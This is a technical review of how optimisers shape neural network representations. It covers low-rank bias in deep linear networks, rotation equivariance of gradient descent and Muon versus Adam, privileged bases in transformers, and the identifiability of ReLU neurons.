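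For two-layer networks, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows the greedy procedure through its first stage as the starting weights shrink to zero, if one direction is strictly best at the start. For later stages, they need further technical assumptions about how training approaches and leaves each intermediate solution. In an experiment that used 30 percent of the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, gradient descent came closer to the greedy path as the starting weights became smaller. They also prove that the starting weights can be much larger in networks with three or more matrices that start from a multiple of the identity. The table for the single measurement shows the reason, which is that after the same growth in the first component, the second is much weaker with three matrices than with two.

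A greedy procedure may not find the map of lowest rank. Finding that map is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A low-rank map can also be the wrong one. If the true map is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and the last entry is missing, the rank-one completion puts 0.5 there instead of 2.

### From one saddle point to the next

Each intermediate solution of the greedy procedure is a saddle point of the full network's loss, which produces a plateau like those in the earlier learning curves. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that training from very small weights passes near a series of such saddle points, with maps of increasing rank, until it reaches a minimum. They proved this only for the path from the first saddle point to the second.

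More can be proved when the training data include every entry of the matrix. Li and colleagues show that, in this case, a symmetric two-layer network that starts from a tiny multiple of the identity passes close to the best approximation of each rank in turn, provided that the components' strengths differ.

Kumar and Haupt (2025) write in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that proving how training proceeds from start to finish remains an open problem, especially for deeper networks. They study networks with one output, including linear ones, near saddle points where the incoming and outgoing weights of some hidden units are all zero. They prove that if training starts close enough to such a point, it stays nearby long enough for these units' weights to settle into a fixed direction while remaining small. In experiments the network then moved to another saddle point of the same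 kind, but they could not prove this step. A linear map with one output has only one component, so the theorem does not cover competition between several components.

Random starting weights are better understood in networks with two layers. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, consider H hidden units whose starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ². For wide networks they derive an approximate equation for the map, which holds with high probability. When the map's directions have aligned with the gradient, it reduces to

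ds/dt = 2 √(s² + σ⁴H²) g.

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for unequal layers, with 2σ²H in place of κ, so a component grows faster once its strength passes σ²H. The slow early period also aligns the map with the task, so the network avoids the kind of saddle point where balanced networks get stuck in reversal learning.

Real training also takes finite steps. Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with finite steps reaches the best map for whitened inputs at any depth if the starting weights are nearly balanced and the starting map is closer to the target than any map of lower rank is. For the target [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the starting map must be less than 1 away, but the zero map is 3.16 away. When the target has several components, the theorem therefore excludes training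 from near zero, where the components appear one at a time. It also requires very small steps. For two layers and a starting map 0.5 away from this target, the largest learning rate it allows is about 0.000000025, whereas a balanced solution is stable at learning rates up to 0.33.

### When the preference weakens or disappears

Large starting weights make gradient descent favour maps with few components less strongly. In Tu and colleagues' equation, this effect depends on σ²H, so widening the network has the same effect as increasing the variance of each weight. For the measurement 3w_11 + w_22 = 3, σ²H values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give the second component strengths of about 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28. The last is close to the 0.30 that a single matrix gives. If every component stays well below σ²H, training is lazy and does not favour low rank.

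Tu and colleagues apply this to a network that must recover a low-rank d-by-d matrix from a noisy copy. If σ²H grows faster than d, the network learns the signal and the noise at the same relative rate and never isolates the matrix. If σ²H grows more slowly than d, the true components pass the threshold first and the network fits them before the noise. It still fits the noise later, so the test error is lowest for a short period in between, and training has to stop then to keep the error low.

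Even larger starting weights cause a different failure. In the models studied in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, the network's random output is then so much larger than the target that, for most of training, the network is learning to output zero.

A large imbalance between the layers also weakens the preference, as in the earlier example with κ = 10. In experiments on their two-by-two example, Razin and Cohen found that balance, depth, small steps and small starting weights all made the missing entry grow more as the error fell. All the runs followed the same curve at first but left it at different points. The largest difference was between runs with two matrices and runs with three.

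The preference for low rank also depends on which entries are in the training data. Suppose the training data contain only w_11 = 1 and w_22 = 1. The matrix with 1 in every position fits and has rank one, but a network that starts from a multiple of the identity ends at the identity, which has rank two. Arora and colleagues use a similar case in their counterexample to the claim that gradient descent minimises the sum of s^p.

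Random starting weights do not help gradient descent find a map with one component. In a two-layer network, w_11 depends only on the weights from input 1 and to output 1, and w_22 depends only on the weights from input 2 and to output 2. The loss is therefore the sum of two losses that share no weights. Starting from very small weights, each input-output pair settles along its own random direction in the hidden layer, and both missing entries equal the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With 100 hidden units, this cosine is typically about 0.1 in size and differs from run to run. Minimising the nuclear norm does not determine the missing entries either, since the norm is 2 for every possible cosine.

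Observing one more entry, w_12 = 1, connects the two losses, and training from very small weights then ends near the matrix of ones. In general, we can draw a line from each observed entry's input to its output. If the inputs and outputs form separate groups with no lines between them, the training data do not make a two-layer network use the same hidden directions for different groups.

### What this means for the hidden units

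A map with fewer components leaves less freedom in the hidden layer. In a layer of 100 units with the smallest possible weights, an invertible map leaves 4,950 dimensions free, a map of rank 5 leaves 485 and a map of rank 1 leaves 99. In the rank-one completion of [[1, 2], [2, ?]], the input and output weights of every active unit lie along (0.45, 0.89), and the units differ only in the size and sign of those weights.

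A preference for few components does not determine how the hidden units mix them when several remain. Gunasekar and colleagues observe that in their symmetric two-layer model, the map's path during training depends only on the map, not on which factorisation produces it, so rotating the hidden layer does not change which components appear or in what order. What becomes sparse can also depend on the architecture. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that the same gradual learning gives few nonzero coordinates in diagonal linear networks but low rank in fully connected ones.

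When one direction is strictly best at each stage, networks that start from different, very small random weights should learn nearly the same maps in the same order. Their components should therefore be nearly the same, though their hidden units will still differ. When the observed entries fall into separate groups, the learned maps can differ too.

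## Do Adam and Muon treat the hidden units differently from gradient descent?

Gradient descent has no preferred hidden axes, so the starting weights determine how the hidden units mix the singular components. Engineers train most large networks with other optimisers. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, gives each weight its own step size. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, gives every singular direction of an update the same size. Adam's results depend on the choice of hidden axes at the start of training, but Muon's do not. There is little evidence that Adam lines up the hidden units with the singular components, and its dependence on the axes does not imply that it does.

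### Gradient descent turns with the hidden layer

Let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to the learned map. By the chain rule, the gradient for W_2 is D W_1^T and the gradient for W_1 is W_2^T D. Now rotate the hidden layer with an orthogonal matrix Q, so that W_1 becomes Q W_1 and W_2 becomes W_2 Q^T. The map stays the same, so D does too, and the gradients become

D W_1^T Q^T and Q W_2^T D.

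These are the old gradients, rotated in the same way as the weights. After a gradient step of any size, the two networks still differ only by Q, so they compute the same map throughout training. The same holds with momentum, because averaging rotated gradients gives the rotated average. An optimiser that preserves this relation between the networks is called rotation-equivariant.

The property does not hold for changes of hidden basis that stretch the axes. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights preserves the map but halves the gradient for the incoming weights, so the original and rescaled networks follow different paths.

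### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, it therefore moves each weight by the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size, unless the gradient is at or very near zero, in which case the weight moves less.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a small example of the difference. A network with one input, two hidden units and one output maps x to x, but should map it to 0. In the first version of the network, unit 1 has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and unit 2 has weights of 0. In the second, all four weights are 0.707. The two versions differ by a 45-degree rotation of the hidden units. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent reduces the output to 0.81x in both versions.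 One step of Adam reduces it to 0.81x in the first version and 0.74x in the second, because Adam changes two weights by 0.1 each in the first and all four by 0.1 each in the second.

Adam is not equivariant under rotations of the hidden units because it squares each gradient entry, and squaring does not commute with rotation. Squaring the entries of (1, 0) leaves (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). Reordering the units commutes with squaring, and flipping their signs does not change the squares, so Adam is equivariant under both of these changes.

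Singh checked this on twelve matrix-sensing tasks. Reordering the hidden units and flipping signs moved the starting weights by about 1.4 times their total size, but the learned map stayed the same up to rounding error. A random rotation moved the weights just as far and changed the learned map by 33 percent of its size.

### Which updates are equivariant

Suppose that an update depends only on the current gradient. Let G stand for the gradient of one weight matrix (not for a change of basis, as before), arranged with one column per hidden unit. Singh shows, using a 2021 result by Soledad Villar and colleagues, that the rule is equivariant exactly when the update has the form

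H(GG^T) G,

where H can be any matrix-valued function. The entries of GG^T are inner products between rows of G, which belong to different inputs or outputs. Rotating the hidden layer replaces G by GQ, and (GQ)(GQ)^T = GG^T, so any rule of this form is equivariant.

Conversely, every equivariant rule gives an update of the form XG, where the matrix X depends only on GG^T. The reflection that preserves every row of G and reverses all hidden directions perpendicular to them does not change the gradient, so under an equivariant rule it cannot change the update either. The rows of the update must then be weighted sums of the rows of G, which makes the update XG for some X. Any two gradients with the same GG^T differ only by a rotation, so the same X works for both.

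For gradient descent, H is a multiple of the identity. For Muon without momentum, H is the inverse square root of GG^T, restricted to the directions where GG^T is nonzero. No rule that applies the same nonlinear function φ to each entry can have this form. Rotating a gradient (x, 0) by an angle t makes its first entry x cos t, so equivariance requires φ(x cos t) = φ(x) cos t for every t. Only linear functions satisfy this.

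The result also gives a test for optimisers that can be described by a norm. Such an optimiser takes the step that reduces the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, as measured by the norm. If rotating the hidden axes never changes the norm, the optimiser is equivariant, provided that it breaks any ties in an equivariant way. Gradient descent, which uses the Frobenius norm, and Muon, which uses the operator norm, both pass. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and closely resembles Adam's first step, fails because its norm is the largest absolute entry of the step, which rotation can change. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees reduces its largest entry from 1 to 0.71. The test cannot identify every equivariant optimiser, because some equivariant rules do not come from any norm.

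In deeper networks, a middle matrix has hidden units on both its input and output sides, so its update must commute with rotations on both sides. Gradient descent and Muon still meet this condition.

### Nine optimisers on one task

Different optimisers can reach different maps when many maps fit the data. Singh tested this by training two-layer networks to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements. The hidden layer had 40 units, enough to represent any 40-by-40 matrix. Each optimiser ran from three random starts, and every run fitted the measurements almost exactly. The recovery error is the distance between the learned and true matrices, divided by the norm of the true matrix.

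| Optimiser | What it does to the gradient | Equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | sets all positive singular values to 1 | yes | 0.00 | 2.9 |
| Gradient descent | uses it unchanged | yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | divides it by one shared number | yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | rescales it with matrices built from past gradients | yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | takes signs of an average | no | 0.42 | 10.6 |
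| Signum | takes signs of a different average | no | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | divides each entry by its recent size | no | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | estimates these sizes from row and column totals | no | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | divides an average of each entry by its recent size | no | 0.57 | 14.4 |

The worst run of an equivariant optimiser had an error of 0.313, and the best run of any other optimiser had 0.337. This gap is narrow, and Singh chose the learning rates by recovery error, which requires knowing the true matrix. Choosing the rate that fitted the data fastest would have given Muon an error of 0.91, placing it among the non-equivariant optimisers. Adam's error depended much less on the learning rate and was between 0.56 and 0.58 at every rate in the main comparison.

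Other experiments in the paper show that equivariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for good recovery. Signum is not equivariant, but its error fell from 0.45 to 0.05 and then to zero when Singh lengthened training from 20,000 steps to 40,000 and then 60,000 and lowered the learning rate more gradually. Shampoo is equivariant, but with a fixed setting it did worse than Adam at four of five larger matrix sizes. Another equivariant rule, which rescales each layer's gradient using the other layer's weights, also did worse than Adam, with an error of 0.61. Singh attributes this result to how fast the rule grows weak components relative to strong ones, a separate property that also affects recovery.

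To find out why Adam does badly, Singh gradually changed it into scalar-Adam, which has the same momentum but uses one step size for all weights. The error fell steadily from 0.57 to 0.20. An intermediate rule, which gave each input and output coordinate its own step size shared across the hidden units, had an error of 0.46. Sharing step sizes this way is enough to make a two-layer network's training equivariant. Singh concludes that broken symmetry explains about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, and that unequal step sizes explain the rest.

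That 30 percent came from changing the rule, which also removed all differences in step size between hidden units. It does not mean that Adam was using a poor hidden basis. The starting weights were independent Gaussians, for which every rotation is equally likely, so no basis can be better than another on average. In the twelve-task test, rotating the starting weights changed Adam's learned maps considerably but did not make their recovery error systematically higher or lower.

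Smaller steps do not make Adam behave like gradient descent either. Singh trained networks to fill in missing data from four aerial and satellite images, each recorded in many bands of light. At a learning rate of 0.000001, scalar-Adam's maps differed from gradient descent's by at most 0.06 percent, while Adam's differed by 5 to 18 percent. Adam's maps were not consistently worse, since neither method predicted the missing data better on every image.

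### Copies of an attention head

Transformers contain the same symmetry as two-layer linear networks. An attention head uses the product W_Q^T W_K of its query and key matrices to compute how strongly one position in a text draws on another. Applying the same rotation to both matrices does not change this product.

Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but one had rotated query and key matrices. Under Adam, their outputs separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair whose weights differed by tiny random amounts. By the end of training, their products W_Q^T W_K were 56 percent apart on average, although the models were about equally accurate on new examples. Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the models stayed together.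 Under Muon, they drifted apart later in training, but so did the control pair, so the cause was probably growing rounding errors.

A similar difference appears in LoRA, which fine-tunes a large model by adding a product of two small matrices to its weights. On a text task, the two products trained with Adam differed by 28 percent, but their losses were almost identical. Adam's dependence on the axes can therefore change what a network learns internally without affecting its performance much.

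### Muon learns components at equal speed

Muon replaces every positive singular value of a gradient matrix with 1. In practice, it approximates this step and adds momentum. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) study an exact version without momentum in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

Suppose the layers are already aligned with each other and with the components of the target. As before, let c and d be the strengths with which the first and second layers carry one component. Gradient descent changes each in proportion to the other, but Muon increases both at rate 1 until their product reaches the target. A component that starts near zero therefore has strength t² at time t. In the worked example, both components have strength 1 at t = 1, and the map is the identity. The weaker component has then reached its target strength, and the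 stronger one reaches its target of 3 at t = 1.73. Gradient descent completes the stronger component first. Muon also has no long plateau, because its steps do not shrink when the weights are small.

Muon's steps do not shrink near a solution, so with a fixed learning rate it keeps stepping back and forth across the solution. Rhee and colleagues show that, for aligned and balanced weights near a solution, halving the learning rate at every step makes Muon converge quickly.

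Since c and d grow at the same rate, Muon conserves c − d, whereas gradient flow conserves c² − d². For whole matrices, the conserved quantity is

√(W_2^T W_2) − √(W_1 W_1^T).

The conservation law for gradient flow holds from the start of training, but Muon's holds only after the layers have aligned. Muon also lets more imbalance build up. Suppose an aligned component starts with c = 0.2 and d = 0.1 and grows to strength 1. Under gradient flow, c² − d² stays at 0.03. Under Muon, the component ends with c = 1.05 and d = 0.95, so c² − d² rises to 0.20.

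When the weights start small, Muon can still reach nearly balanced solutions because c and d start close together and alignment takes less time. In a simple model with one component and several hidden units, Rhee and colleagues find that the misalignment between the layers falls as the fourth power of t/α, where α is the starting weight size. Alignment with the target can be slower if the hidden layer is narrower than the target. In a model with one hidden unit and two possible components, the misalignment falls with exponent 2(1 − 1/s), where s is the ratio of the components' strengths. The exponent is 1.33 when one component is three times as strong as the other and 0.18 when it is 10 percent stronger. These rates come from approximate calculations that agree with simulations, not from general proofs.

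For wide hidden layers, Rhee and colleagues also designed a schedule that aligns the weights in two steps. If the columns of W_1 start mutually perpendicular with length α, and so do the rows of W_2, a first step of size α adds each layer's starting weights to the other's. Each component then takes its hidden direction from the starting sum m_k, as in gradient descent. A much larger second step aligns the layers with the target. Rhee and colleagues use the schedule to demonstrate the theory and do not recommend it for general use.

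Muon thus changes the order in which a network learns its components, but it does not favour the singular basis in the hidden layer. Because Muon is equivariant, Gaussian starting weights again make every rotation of the final hidden layer equally likely.

Adam has no comparable conservation law. After training on the 40-by-40 task, the imbalance matrix W_1 W_1^T − W_2^T W_2 had a Frobenius norm of 0.06 for gradient descent, 1.65 for Muon and 5.37 for Adam. An Adam-trained network may therefore be far from the minimum-weight-norm solutions, in which case the read vectors no longer determine the write vectors.

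### Does losing the order do any harm?

Learning strong components first favors simple maps, and researchers disagree about how much it matters that Muon lacks this preference. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested a linear network with seven sources of input and seven kinds of output. Each source encoded the same four numbers differently, and the task was always to turn each number into the same fixed vector. All examples passed through one shared hidden layer of 64 units, and training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings.

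With gradient descent, the network learned a hidden layer of approximate rank 4 and gave the right answers for the 35 pairings left out of training. With an exact version of Muon without momentum, it also fitted the training pairings but failed on most of the others. The hidden layer trained with Muon had a much higher effective rank, which suggests that the network learned the pairings separately instead of learning the structure they shared.

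The results of an image experiment were more mixed. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to handwritten digits, whose position revealed the label, and then tested the network on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent learned more about the digit before relying on the pixel, and did better than Muon. When the pixel was bright, it became the dominant feature, so gradient descent learned it first and did worse than Muon.

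Singh found a similar trade-off by adding many weak components to the rank-3 target. Muon recovered the whole matrix best when the weak components made up less than about 4 percent of its squared size, and gradient descent did better above that. The crossover ranged from about 1 to 8 percent across the ten random starts.

In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) point out that Muon also removes unwanted components faster. If a two-layer network starts with a component of strength 0.01 that the target does not contain, aligned Muon removes it by t = 0.1. Under gradient flow, the component still has half its initial strength at t = 50, because its rate of change depends on the square of its strength. This comparison assumes that the data determine the entire target. When some entries are missing, fitting the data may not require removing the extra component.

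Results for larger networks are mixed too. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports that Muon beat a version of Adam on a small language model but lost to it on a small image model. The paper, all but one section of which was written by an AI system, argues that keeping many directions active is useful for some tasks and unnecessary for others. Taken together, the experiments suggest that the effect of Muon's equal growth depends mainly on the data, because it helps when weak components carry real information and can hurt when they carry noise or shortcuts.

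### Preferred axes in the residual stream

Evidence that Adam creates special axes in practice comes mainly from the transformer's residual stream, where nothing in the architecture should make any axis special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured the kurtosis of the stream's coordinates, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. Without special axes, the coordinates should look roughly Gaussian, but their kurtosis was far above 3.

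The three researchers considered two other explanations. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer uses it and does not treat all directions equally, and computer arithmetic rounds each coordinate separately. Their experiments ruled out both, leaving Adam as the likely cause. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested Adam more directly by training small language models with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent. Only the models trained with Adam had high kurtosis in the stream's coordinates.

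The combined evidence is persuasive because theory predicts the difference. When the architecture has no special axes and the starting weights are Gaussian, Adam can create such axes but stochastic gradient descent cannot. High kurtosis shows that some coordinates behave unusually, but it does not show that each coordinate has its own meaning.

Adam can also benefit from the ordinary axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the gradients before giving them to Adam and rotated its updates back. This changes the axes in which Adam works but not the network's function or architecture. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed the training of a GPT-2 language model by 16 percent and of an image transformer by 96 percent. It made little difference to a ResNet, an older type of image network.

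Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same unit did not hurt Adam's performance. Maes and colleagues infer that Adam gains little from giving one unit's incoming weights different step sizes. The benefit of the ordinary axes seems to come from differences between units or layers.

### Does Adam line up units with singular components?

In one experiment, Maes and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient every 200 steps and ran Adam in the resulting coordinates. GPT-2 trained faster this way than with the ordinary axes. This shows that the gradient's singular directions are good axes for Adam, but not that Adam would turn the hidden units towards them, because the researchers had to supply the axes. The singular directions of a gradient can also differ from those of the learned map.

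Sabanayagam and Lucey derive equations for how Adam and sign descent learn singular components, but they assume that the hidden units are already aligned with the components. For these two optimisers, they choose coordinates in which every weight matrix is diagonal, so each unit carries one component from the start. The off-diagonal weights are exactly zero and stay zero. With sign descent, a tiny nonzero off-diagonal weight would start to move as fast as any other weight.

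Without that assumption, sign descent can leave each hidden unit with a mix of components. For example, let the target be [[3, 0], [0, 1]], whose singular directions lie along the input and output axes. Suppose unit 1 starts by reading and writing a very small multiple of (2, 1), and unit 2 the same multiple of (3, −2). Sign descent increases the size of all eight weights at the same speed, so the differences between their starting sizes soon become negligible. With very small steps, unit 1 ends up reading and writing (1.22, 0.71) and unit 2 ends up reading and writing (1.22, −0.71), so each unit carries half of each component.

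From the same start, gradient descent gives unit 1 about 31 percent of the stronger component and 69 percent of the weaker one. Sign descent evens out these shares instead of giving each unit its own component. Adam also tends to move weights at similar speeds, though it will not follow sign descent exactly, especially when its averages lag behind the gradient.

Two other findings are sometimes relevant but do not settle the question. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main directions of curvature in trained networks lie closer to individual weights than random directions would, but these are directions in the space of all weights, not input or output directions of the learned map. Adam sped up alignment in the linear autoencoders of Bao and colleagues, but the training objectives already favoured aligned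 units, so Adam may simply have reached the minimum sooner.

A direct test would be to train the same linear network with Adam and with gradient descent, without a penalty that favours aligned units, and compare how much of each singular component every unit carries. The test should also include runs with the inputs and outputs rotated. If Adam favours the singular components themselves, the units should still align with them after the rotation, whereas if it favours only the data's coordinates, the units should align with the components only when these happen to line up with the coordinates.

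## Are individual neurons meaningful once the network is nonlinear?

Most networks apply an activation function to each hidden coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates a role they lack in a linear network. A ReLU network's function can determine its hidden neurons up to order and scale. Two networks trained on the same task can still end up with different neurons, because they usually do not learn exactly the same function.

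### What can pass through an activation function

In a linear network, the second layer can undo any invertible matrix G that one applies to the hidden layer. With an activation function σ between the layers, undoing G requires a matrix B such that

σ(Gz) = B σ(z)

for every vector z of inputs to the hidden neurons.

For ReLU, few matrices meet this condition. Suppose that a row of G mixes two neurons, giving g_1 z_1 + g_2 z_2. There must then be numbers b_1 and b_2 such that

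ReLU(g_1 z_1 + g_2 z_2) = b_1 ReLU(z_1) + b_2 ReLU(z_2).

At z = (−1, 0) the right side is zero, so g_1 cannot be negative, and the same argument applies to g_2. At z = (1, 0) the equation gives b_1 = g_1. At z = (1, −1) it becomes ReLU(g_1 − g_2) = g_1, which holds only if g_1 or g_2 is zero. Since G is invertible, each of its rows therefore has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, so G can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

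Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices pass through several common activation functions:

| Activation function | Changes of hidden basis that pass through |
|---|---|
| none (linear layer) | every invertible matrix |
| sigmoid | reordering |
| ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling |
| leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs | reordering and positive rescaling |
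| Gaussian bump | reordering and sign flips |
| square, cube or higher power | reordering and any nonzero rescaling |

Networks A and B from the first example compute the same map without an activation function, but different functions with a ReLU after the first layer. For the input (1, −1), only the first unit of A is active, and it contributes (2, 1) to the output. In B, only the second unit is active, and it contributes (1, −1). Someone could therefore tell the two networks apart by testing their behaviour.

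### When the function determines the neurons

A ReLU neuron with read vector r, write vector w and bias b (a constant added to its input) outputs zero on one side of the boundary r · x + b = 0, and adds w r^T x plus a constant to the network's output on the other side. When the input crosses this boundary, the matrix that describes the network's local behaviour changes by w r^T. A linear network's function determines only the sum of these rank-one terms, but the function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer determines each term separately, as long as no two neurons share a boundary.

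In deeper networks, a later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to use these bends to reconstruct a network's weights. Grillo and Montúfar build on their method in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). They prove that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is an open set of weights in which each choice of weights is determined by the network's function, up to reordering and positive rescaling. Earlier theorems covered only some network shapes, such as those whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

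Adding biases and two layers of ReLUs to the earlier network of three 100-by-100 matrices gives it 30,300 parameters. The linear network had 20,000 free dimensions for an invertible map, but the ReLU network has 200 at an identifiable parameter setting, one for the scale of each hidden neuron.

Because the set is open, the result survives any small enough change to the weights and does not depend on an exact coincidence among them. But an open set can be small, and the theorem does not show that training ends inside this one. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of weights that the network's function does not determine, even though no smaller version of the network could compute that function.

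Suppose, for example, that the first hidden layer computes ReLU(x_1) and ReLU(x_2), and that both neurons in the second hidden layer have positive incoming weights and biases. The second layer's inputs are never negative, so its neurons are always active and behave exactly like linear units. We can mix them slightly and undo the mixing in the output layer, just as in a linear network. Neither neuron is redundant if the output needs two dimensions.

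### Duplicate, cancelling and silent neurons

Wide networks usually have more neurons than their function needs, which allows further changes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) list these changes for networks with one hidden layer. They define a feature as a neuron's activity across a set of inputs, and prove that every change they list adds, duplicates or scales features in the hidden layer, or reverses one of these operations. Braun and colleagues' ReLU test included an example of each, but none of its added neurons had outgoing weights. Added neurons can have outgoing weights if their contributions to the output cancel.

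Some cancelling groups are specific to the activation function. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a pair of ReLU neurons with opposite incoming weights can compute a linear function, and the contributions of several such pairs can add up to zero.

These operations greatly change the representational similarity matrix, which is a sum of one rank-one matrix per neuron. Multiplying a silent neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its contribution to the matrix by 100 and leaves the output unchanged. Theiss and colleagues measured how closely a ReLU network's matrix can be made to correlate with a fixed reference, such as one from brain recordings. For a given function, the range of possible correlations grows with the network's width until it reaches limits that are the same for every function.

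If the test inputs are linearly independent once a constant 1 is appended to each, those limits are 1 and −1. With P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach them, or 1,224 for 50 images. A network with that many extra neurons could therefore match a set of brain data almost perfectly, or show almost the opposite pattern, without any change in what it computes.

As in linear networks, penalising large weights removes much of this freedom. For each boundary, let β be the sum of |r|w over the neurons that share it, where r now includes the bias. Theiss and colleagues prove that the smallest total squared weight is twice the sum of the lengths of the β vectors, provided that the neurons on boundaries with nonzero β can produce the whole function. At this minimum, the added features disappear, and each boundary contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion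 to the length of its β. For ReLU, this matrix is unique if the rank-one matrices formed from each β and its read direction are linearly independent.

In Network A with a ReLU, both neurons have a β of length √5, so the smallest total is 8.94. At that minimum, unit 1 has input weights (1.50, 0) and output weights (1.34, 0.67). The linear version can reach a total of 8, but its units can mix the two components in any rotation. In the ReLU network, each active neuron must compute one of the two original features, although a feature can be split among several identical neurons.

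The result compares networks that already compute the same function. It does not show that training finds the smallest weights, or that two training runs find the same function.

### Rotating the axes of trained networks

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested directly whether a trained network's own axes differ from rotated ones. The researchers trained AlexNet, an early image network, to recognise places. They then compared each unit with labelled images of nearly 1,200 visual concepts, including objects, textures and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions showing that concept.

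They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer and repeated the test. The rotated layer detected 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Rotation preserves the information in the layer, since the next layer could begin by reversing it, so the loss depends entirely on the choice of axes. The result contradicted an earlier report by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units.

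A random rotation mixes all 256 units, so the test compares the network's axes with typical alternatives. It does not show that the network's axes are the best ones for finding concepts, and it can count only concepts that someone has labelled.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50, a deeper image network built from blocks whose outputs are added to their inputs. In the ordinary version, a ReLU follows each addition, and rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. When they trained a version without those ReLUs, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function after the addition, the rotated axes were slightly more interpretable than the originals.

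This is the closest experimental parallel to a deep linear network. The modified networks are still nonlinear because they have activation functions elsewhere, but nothing acts on each tested coordinate separately, and those coordinates lose their advantage. The networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so rotation had fewer to remove. But rotation increased the count in ConvNeXt, which shows that its original axes had no large advantage obscured by the low count.

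A different kind of test rotates the inputs to the activation functions, so that the later layers receive altered activity. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) started with a small image network that classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 92 percent accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn.

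In a linear network, the next layer would learn to reverse each rotation, but here retraining could not recover the lost accuracy, and the damage increased with depth. Replacing the frozen layers with untrained random ones did about as much damage. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error significantly.

Godfrey and colleagues had used a similar test with a control, in which they reordered and rescaled the neurons. Later layers can in theory undo these changes, and retraining restored much more of the accuracy after them than after a random rotation. The harm therefore comes from mixing neurons rather than from disturbing the layer in general.

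### A basis can matter without being unique

Nonlinear networks can solve the same task with different sets of neurons. In the XOR task, for example, the network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. One solution adds the neurons ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). Another uses ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), and subtracts twice the second from the first.

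| Input | Target | Neurons of first solution | First solution rotated by 45° | Neurons of second solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Rotating the inputs to the first solution's neurons by 45 degrees gives (0, 1) the same hidden activity as (0, 0). No output layer can then give the two inputs different answers, so retraining cannot help. Yet the second solution works perfectly with quite different neurons, and retraining the output layer could correct for a rotation of less than 45 degrees in the first.

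The two solutions agree on the four training inputs but differ on some others. At (0.5, 0.5), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. The theorems about identifiable weights assume that the whole function is known, but a training task supplies only some of its values. In Theiss and colleagues' XOR experiment, gradient descent from random starts produced six different two-neuron networks. These fell into two families that computed different functions and had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

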